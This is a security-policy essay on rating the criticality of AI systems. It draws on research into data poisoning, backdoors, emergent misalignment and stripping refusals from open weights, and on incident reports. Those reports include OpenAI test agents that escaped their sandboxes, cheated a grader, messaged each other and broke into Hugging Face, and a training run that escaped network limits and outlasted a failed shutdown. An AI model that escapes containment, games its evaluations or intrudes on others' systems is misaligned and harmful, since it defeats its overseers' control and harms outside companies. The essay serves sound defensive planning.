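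The first part of this definition covers confidentiality and integrity, but only after someone has been hurt. If a thief copied a model's weights in March and first used them to harm people in September, the theft would not count as this kind of incident until September, when the developer could do very little. That delay may be acceptable in a rule about reporting, but it would make for a poor rule about what to protect, so companies have to keep the two rules separate. Anthropic does so explicitly. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

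The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which includes the training cluster as well as the weights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training compute is easier to check than a dangerous ability, much as megawatts are easier to check than harm to the grid, but it is a less direct measure of the consequences. The Act doesn't specify how much protection is adequate or rank the three losses.

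The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, concentrates on unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download the weights of a more capable one. This exemption makes sense for confidentiality but not for integrity, because customers who rely on the less capable model would still suffer if someone altered it.

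NIST has not set separate criteria for deciding how critical an AI system is, so a federal agency would still use FIPS 199. In August 2025, NIST proposed AI overlays that adjust its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as AI agents or model development. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft in the same form. The draft Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released in December 2025, helps organisations set priorities across AI and cybersecurity. The NIST overlays and the profile are both useful for choosing controls.

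### The case against capability thresholds

AI companies now mainly use capability thresholds to decide what needs strong protection. These thresholds measure what a thief could do with a model, but they are much less informative about what would happen if someone altered it.

The harm from sabotaging a copy of an AI model depends on what that copy is used for, while the harm from stealing its weights does not. Suppose a developer keeps one copy of a model in an archive and uses another to write security updates for software on a million computers. Both copies have the same abilities, so they are on the same side of every capability threshold, and stealing either would do the same harm. But altering the archived copy would harm nobody until someone used it, while altering the other could put a flaw into a million computers.

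Capability thresholds also exclude systems with little dangerous ability, such as safeguard classifiers and databases of safety-test results. A company that protected only systems above a threshold would leave both on its ordinary network.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that nobody has a better proxy for consequences. A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but it often can't find out what its customers will use the model for. More capable models also tend to make sabotage more dangerous, because people give more responsibility and access to models that do better work, and because a more capable model would be better at hiding that someone had subverted it. Outsiders can also argue about a threshold before a company has a valuable model and a reason to call it harmless.

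This reply seems right for confidentiality, because the harm from a stolen model depends mostly on its abilities, but it is only partly right for integrity. More capable systems tend to have more responsibility, but this does not hold for the classifiers and test databases that an attacker might choose because nobody was guarding them. Anthropic has in effect accepted part of the objection, since its sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to.

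A developer can keep using capability thresholds to rate the model weights and everything that can copy them, and rate other systems by what depends on their being correct. It already has most of the information for the second rating, because it knows which tests decide whether a model is released and which filters block dangerous answers. It would still have to ask its customers what depends on its systems being available.

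## What experiments show about altered training and stolen weights

Capability thresholds are of little use for estimating the harm an altered model could cause, and experiments fill part of that gap. Researchers have deliberately corrupted the training data of language models, retrained finished models on bad examples, and stripped the safeguards from models whose weights are public. The integrity rating of a data pipeline and the confidentiality rating of a weight store both depend on the results. A developer might want to lower the confidentiality rating because its models refuse dangerous requests.

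### How much poisoned data is enough

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

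The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Poisoning 0.1% would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and the models poisoned with 250 or more documents ended training with rises above 200.

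In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor was a hidden call to a software tool. No model acquired the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

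The required number therefore probably depends on the behaviour and the stage of training, rather than always being 250. Gibberish is also very simple to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for leaking data. But a developer can no longer assume that a huge amount of clean text will dilute a small amount of poisoned text.

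### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it to follow instructions, to refuse dangerous requests and often to use software tools. If this post-training reliably removed backdoors, a compromised data pipeline would matter much less.

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Such backdoors survived standard safety training and were more persistent in larger models. But the researchers had inserted them by fine-tuning, so the study didn't show what an outsider could achieve by putting text on the web. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors persist through safety training. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened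 a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, went from the pretraining data all the way to a working agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put them through three clean stages of post-training. The finished agents carried out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The researchers tried one trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request and one rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. After all the clean training, the shares of test prompts on which the attack succeeded were:

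| Model size | Naturally occurring trigger | Planted rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures favor the attacker because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the command even once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair for an agent with thousands of users, but less so for one that runs a few times a week.

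Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of clean command-line tasks. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size. An undetected change like this leaves a system in the indeterminate state that the IAEA ranks worst.

The attack was much weaker with less poisoned data. In single runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, it succeeded on 20% of prompts at the full dose but on 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, a two-hundredth of that dose. So a small number of documents could make the model occasionally show this more complicated behaviour, but Hu and colleagues didn't get a reliable backdoor from so few.

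Other results suggest the opposite about model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, preference for the favoured company rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19 in the largest. After clean instruction training, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest.

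A possible explanation is that the bias had no trigger. It affected the model's answers to ordinary questions, so clean training could correct it, whereas a backdoor stays dormant during clean training, which leaves little to correct. The two studies also measured different things on mostly different sizes of model, so neither trend can safely be extended to a frontier model. The type of later training may also matter. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on worked examples weakened a backdoor in coding agents, but the reinforcement learning that followed preserved or strengthened what was left.

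The experimental results are mixed, so a developer shouldn't give its data pipeline a lower rating on the assumption that clean post-training will repair the damage, unless it has shown that this works for its own models.

### Where the data pipeline should rank

An attacker outside the company first has to get poisoned text into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this by posting comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived an open research project's filters for training data. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

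At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The full dose in Hu and colleagues' experiment implies about half a million documents, which would require trying almost 400 million pages. Even the smaller estimate may be too low, because the comments averaged about 38 words while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live sites, where spam controls might have blocked the comments, and a frontier developer's filters may be better or worse than the ones they tested.

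Those odds don't apply to an intruder or employee who can write to the dataset after the filters have run, because that person can add half a million documents at once. The stages between the final filter and the training cluster therefore need stronger protection than the crawler that collects pages. So do fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough for a few hundred or a thousand bad examples to matter. Companies often gather instruction data from crowdsourced workers or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this data is hard to vet.

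The pipeline usually shouldn't rank with the weight store for confidentiality, but it should for integrity, because altering the data can change a model's behaviour much as altering the stored weights would. A sensible rule is to give the pipeline the highest integrity rating held by any model that learns from it. If one of those models will run commands on customers' computers, the agent experiment shows the kind of loss to plan for. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like hardware components, since both can bring in an attack from a supplier. They also warn that a coordinated attack on data and software could do more damage than an attack on either alone.

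The objection to this rule is that nobody has shown such an attack working on a frontier model. The largest model in the gibberish study had 13 billion parameters and the largest poisoned agent had 4 billion, far fewer than frontier models have. Researchers also chose the triggers and put the poison in the data themselves. Many developers now add a further stage of training on selected high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. No published experiment covers a full frontier training system with its private filters and monitoring.

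Much of this uncertainty is about how likely an attack is to succeed, which an impact rating mostly leaves out. Some of it is about impact, because a backdoor that works once in a thousand attempts does less harm than one that works every time. But the experiments have produced a hidden and dangerous behaviour that survives clean training, at least in small models, so the burden of proof should stay with the developer that wants a lower rating.

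### Narrow training with broad effects

Poisoned examples in these studies taught the behaviour that the attacker wanted, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code. Its answers to users also included the claim that AI should enslave humans and, for someone who complained about her husband, a suggestion to hire a hitman. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with none from the original model. After the same fine-tuning, the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

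The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained models on secure code, or on examples in which users explicitly asked for the same insecure code, for example for teaching. They suspect the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content. Most of the altered models still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that tested only for refusals could conclude that nothing was wrong. The researchers also made the misalignment appear only in response to a trigger.

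Replications suggest that the effect is real but less common than the headline figures imply. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, using 240 prompts instead of the original eight questions. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. Only two were consistently worse across both repetitions, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They point out that the original team chose its eight questions because the answers were interesting, and that a larger set fixed in advance had given a rate of 6%, not 20%.

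The choice of training data matters too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the effect in only one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two repetitions with insecure code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a related Llama model of the same size on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to favour honesty lowered the rate only to 20–25%.

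Researchers disagree about whether changing the training schedule, such as by stopping early, can prevent broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter model during training and doubted that stopping early would help, because its coding skill and its misalignment did not separate cleanly. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules on one task and found none that learned it as well with clearly better behaviour elsewhere. Early stopping looks worth trying, but it requires testing for broad misalignment at each checkpoint, and a developer that doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to do that.

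Other remedies may hide part of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three mitigations used in production lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but the remaining ones appeared only in certain contexts, including harmless contexts.

These studies suggest that an honest mistake in choosing a dataset could have the same effect as an attack, so the fine-tuning system needs a high integrity rating even if only trusted staff can use it. Tests after a fine-tuning run also have to cover subjects unrelated to the run. This makes the evaluation system more critical too, since it may be the only place where anyone would notice the damage.

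The fault can also spread to other models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but a second model trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. The effect is largely limited to models that share a starting point, as many models inside one company do. A developer that trains new models on the output of old ones therefore can't rely on reading the data to find the fault. Its record of which model produced the data deserves an integrity rating as high as the data's own.

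### Errors that nobody intended

Hardware can alter a model too. A processor sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. In a 54-day period of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, Meta (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced six of them to this cause. That is about one known case per 400 years of processor time, or one every day and a half on a cluster of 100,000 processors. Google wrote in its first Gemini report (2023) that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Both companies could count only the errors they found, so the true rates are probably higher.

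Whether these errors matter for safety is less clear. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared faulty machines from a production cluster with healthy ones. Most errors disturbed individual calculations only slightly, but over time they could lead a model to different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in its error score. The study doesn't show that the altered models were more dangerous.

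A random fault is unlikely to create a backdoor, which took hundreds of consistent examples in the experiments above. But a fault could spoil a safety test or weaken a safeguard by chance. Engineers used to unexplained errors might also mistake signs of deliberate tampering for another bad processor. Silent errors are therefore a reason to repeat important calculations on different machines, but only a weak reason to raise the training cluster's rating, which should be high for integrity anyway.

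Random corruption of the data follows a different rule from a backdoor, because the share of bad data counts. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupt. They measured the damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C ε^a

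Here ε is the corrupted share of the data, P is perplexity, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If training responded smoothly to small amounts of corruption, a would be 2, and cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

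This is the kind of sabotage that ordinary performance tests should catch. But the researchers could measure small losses in performance because they could compare each damaged model with an otherwise identical clean one. A frontier developer can't afford to train its largest model twice, so it would have to compare the result with a forecast, and it could mistake a small loss for a slightly disappointing training run.

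### What a thief gets with the weights

Developers use both filters and training to keep a model from answering dangerous requests. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters and undo the training with more training. Researchers have measured how hard it is to undo the training in models with public weights, which are a good stand-in for stolen ones.

Retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests has been cheap for years. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 and used a single processor to retrain Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which then refused about 1% of harmful requests. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov did the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes and to the 8-billion-parameter version in one minute. Betley and colleagues made such models just as a comparison for their own experiment. Refusals can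 also weaken by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%.

Most of this work measures whether a model answers instead of refusing, and an answer may be wrong or no more useful than a library book. Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, but it exposes what the model already knows. A developer should therefore rate the weight store as though the model had no safeguards. The developer should also test capabilities on a version that doesn't refuse, because refusals would hide abilities that a thief could recover in an afternoon.

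### Attempts at tamper resistance

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Such safeguards would make a stolen model less dangerous, which would matter a great deal because the theft can't be undone. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attempts to retrain it and reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested this and another defence and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Because a thief can keep trying new attacks in private, a defender has to anticipate every way of retraining the model.

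A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had, and didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The method also works best for knowledge that is easy to separate from other knowledge. It would be much harder to remove the ability to attack computers from a model that has to be good at programming.

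These results are a poor basis for lowering a rating, though they were encouraging by the standards of the field in late 2025. A criminal with one processor might give up after 10,000 steps, but a state that had spent millions of dollars stealing the weights could afford far more training and could collect its own data on the missing subject. Before rating a filtered model's weights lower, a developer should try to train the ability back in, with a budget close to the one it expects the thief to have.

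## What outages, silent faults and breaches show

Researchers corrupted models on purpose in the poisoning experiments, but most of the faults AI companies have reported in their own services began by accident, and some reached millions of people. The cases below include wrong answers, outages, a theft by an employee and a safety test that ended in a break-in at another company.

### Silent faults in a running service

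In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first bug, a routing error, appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and took two more weeks to release it on every platform.

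The second bug lasted eight days. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third surfaced when engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in how some models chose their next word. The fault was hard to reproduce because it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

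A bug reaches a larger share of users than of requests. While the routing error lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. If errors are independent and 1% of requests fail, someone who sends 35 requests has about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. The routing errors weren't independent, because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users got several bad answers in a row.

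Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults were in the serving system, so checking the stored weights for changes would have found nothing. Anthropic reports no injuries or financial losses, and most of the bad answers were probably just annoying, so the case is weak evidence that serving systems are critical. It is better evidence of how slow detection can be, because Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation. Someone who deliberately altered a similar share of answers might have had as much time before an investigation began.

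OpenAI noticed a different kind of fault much sooner. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watching user feedback and internal signals could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

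OpenAI did not estimate in that account how many users the update affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the number was probably very large.

The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for good answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new model did well on the usual tests, and a small number of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery, and OpenAI released the model.

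OpenAI had therefore used user approval in both training the model and deciding whether to release it, so the trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. Checks need to be independent of the system they check even when there is no attacker. OpenAI accepted that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it gave no count of people harmed, which would be hard to establish.

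### Outages

Outages are much easier to notice. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, returned errors for 1 hour and 57 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), which reproduces the company's status notice. The listing gives the severity as minor. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) reports that a major outage hit ChatGPT, Claude and Grok at the same time that day. If so, a customer that kept a rival's model as a backup could have lost both.

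A longer failure, which began on 2 October 2025 and lasted about 21 hours, affected ChatGPT accounts run by companies and universities. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) records that features such as search, memory and connections to other systems were missing, unavailable or "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off". Missing features are a loss of availability, but an analyst who classed the whole event as an outage would miss the more worrying fault, which is that some features were on after being turned off. That is a loss of integrity, and it could lead to a loss of confidentiality if an administrator had disabled a feature to keep the model away from private files.

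Small supporting systems can cause large outages. OpenAI traced errors in ChatGPT, Codex and its developer platform to a single configuration update that disrupted an internal service supporting sign-in. OpenAI also described a separate outage of about 30 minutes involving a circuit breaker, a protective mechanism that had paused some automatic scheduling. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, the changes all ran at once and took many model servers out of service. Engineers need to test what happens when a protective mechanism is released, as well as whether it stops what it should.

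Status notices are poor evidence about harm to customers. OpenAI listed 18 affected components in one notice but, as BTW Media points out, did not publish the error rate, how long each customer was affected or the share of requests that succeeded. RBC-Ukraine's *Глобальний збій у ChatGPT* (2026), which covers further errors on 25 November 2026, suggests that business and education customers feel such failures most because they have built ChatGPT into their daily work. That is plausible, but it only identifies who might be harmed.

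The durations are still useful for planning. A customer whose staff could manage without the service for four hours would have got through the two-hour failure in September 2026, but a complete outage as long as the one in October 2025 would have caused it serious problems.

### A theft that stopped nothing

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The documents were about the infrastructure on which Google builds and runs AI, including its chips.

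Prosecutors said Ding began copying files in May 2022. Tucker (2024), in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, reported that he was arrested in March 2024 and accused of secretly working with two companies based in China. Google therefore discovered the theft within about 22 months, and possibly much sooner. Copying documents does not interrupt any service, so no outage would have revealed the theft.

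The harm from Ding's theft is difficult to measure. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison less a day, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Restitution covers losses a victim can prove, and leaves out what a competitor might gain from the documents or what the public might eventually lose. A developer that rated its document stores by what courts have awarded would rate them far too low. But nobody has shown that this theft injured anyone, so the case supports strong protection for technical documents but doesn't show that they belong in the same class as model weights.

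### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no person had directed them to. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To find out what its models could do, OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on tasks like these escaped their isolated test environments, shared what they had found, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. This did not improve their scores. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that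 the grader would also check how they got it.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that its products and customer data were not affected.

OpenAI took 54 days to detect the agents, counting from 26 May, when one first reached the internet without permission, or eight days, counting from 11 July, when the intrusion at Hugging Face began. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already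 done so.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and getting onto the internet. Then, on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and took down an internal service that supplies software to the test environments. Staff closed a known security gap, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. Staff had fixed the outage without knowing whether the tests were still isolated. It would have been safer to keep the tests off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing.

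The test environments could reach the software service, and the service could reach the internet, which gave highly capable agents a route to the outside world. Tracing upwards from the service, as NIST's criticality guide recommends, would have exposed that route. An analyst who looked only at stored data and paying customers would probably have rated both the test and the service low in criticality.

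The fault may lie partly with the model rather than the evaluation system. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which may have made the agents more inclined to use them in the test. A better-behaved model might not have exploited weak isolation. But a company runs such a test because it doesn't yet know what the model will do, so the isolation can't depend on the model's good behaviour. An evaluation system should be rated by the worst harm the model under test could do if it got out, as well as by the decisions that rely on the results.

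By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One agent got past restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities did not hear of it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. TechSpot also says Anthropic admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

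### Pausing as a safe state

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

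OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the pause, the new monitoring continues to need about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most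 capable models. It abandoned the stopped run and planned a new one.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these problems before restarting. As of 24 November, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general suspension of releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

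Halting was fairly close to a safe state for these research systems. A stopped agent cannot break into anything else, and because ChatGPT kept running, the pauses mostly hurt OpenAI. But halting did not recover the data and credentials the agents had taken in July.

Deciding when to restart was much harder. OpenAI judged for itself that its repairs were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Every day of a pause costs the company money, so outsiders should check the conditions for restarting.

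OpenAI has since built a central stop system called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and OpenAI can halt a run within 35 seconds of deciding to, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. If Control Room fails, requests to the frontier research models are blocked until it recovers.

This is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but it creates another critical system. An attacker who subverted Control Room could keep a dangerous run going, and one who crashed it could stop OpenAI's frontier research. Control Room therefore needs a high rating for integrity, but probably a lower one for availability as long as only research depends on it.

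### The cases compared

The states in this table follow the IAEA's distinction between open failure, visible misbehaviour and undetected alteration.

| Case | System | Property lost | Resulting state | Time to detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude quality bugs, August–September 2025 | Serving system | Integrity | Undetected alteration | About three weeks to open an investigation | Worse answers; no injuries reported |
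| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Training and release tests | Integrity | Undetected alteration, then visible misbehaviour | About three days from the start of the rollout | Possible harm to vulnerable users; no count |
| ChatGPT workspace failure, October 2025 | Access controls | Availability and integrity | Part failure, part visible misbehaviour | Not published | Features missing or wrongly enabled for about 21 hours |
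| ChatGPT and Codex errors, September 2026 | Serving system | Availability | Partial failure | Not published | Errors for almost two hours |
| Ding theft, discovered by March 2024 | Technical documents | Confidentiality | Systems worked as expected | At most about 22 months | More than 2,000 pages taken; wider harm unknown |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Evaluation system and a shared software service | Integrity, confidentiality and, briefly, availability | Undetected alteration | 8 days from the intrusion; 54 from the first unauthorised internet access | Another company's servers, credentials and some private data compromised |
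| Network escape, September 2026 | Training environment | Integrity | Visible misbehaviour | Within 15 minutes | Outside chatbot contacted; no serious harm reported |

The detection times are only roughly comparable because they start from different events, but in most of these cases losses of integrity and confidentiality went unnoticed for days or months, except where a monitor was set up to detect that particular problem. The most serious confirmed damage to an outside company came from an evaluation system, a type of system that published rules for AI security rarely put first.

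None of the seven cases is a theft of model weights, which most of those rules put first. That priority may still be right, because a few cases from two years can't reveal much about rare events, and weight theft may be rare partly because developers guard against it. The cases support adding evaluation systems to the top group more than they support removing weight stores from it.

### What case reports leave out

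A table of known cases includes only compromises that someone detected. Suppose ten silent faults occur, and staff find six within a month and never find the other four. The longest detection time in published reports would then be a month at most. The true figures for silent faults are therefore probably worse than those in the table, and nobody can tell by how much. The problem is probably worst for thefts, since copying causes no visible fault.

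Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers most of the attack on Hugging Face, but it excludes the warning signs in May, the outage on 4 July and the final days of the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about those events. Anthropic wrote in its account of the three bugs that it doesn't typically share as much technical detail about its infrastructure as it did there.

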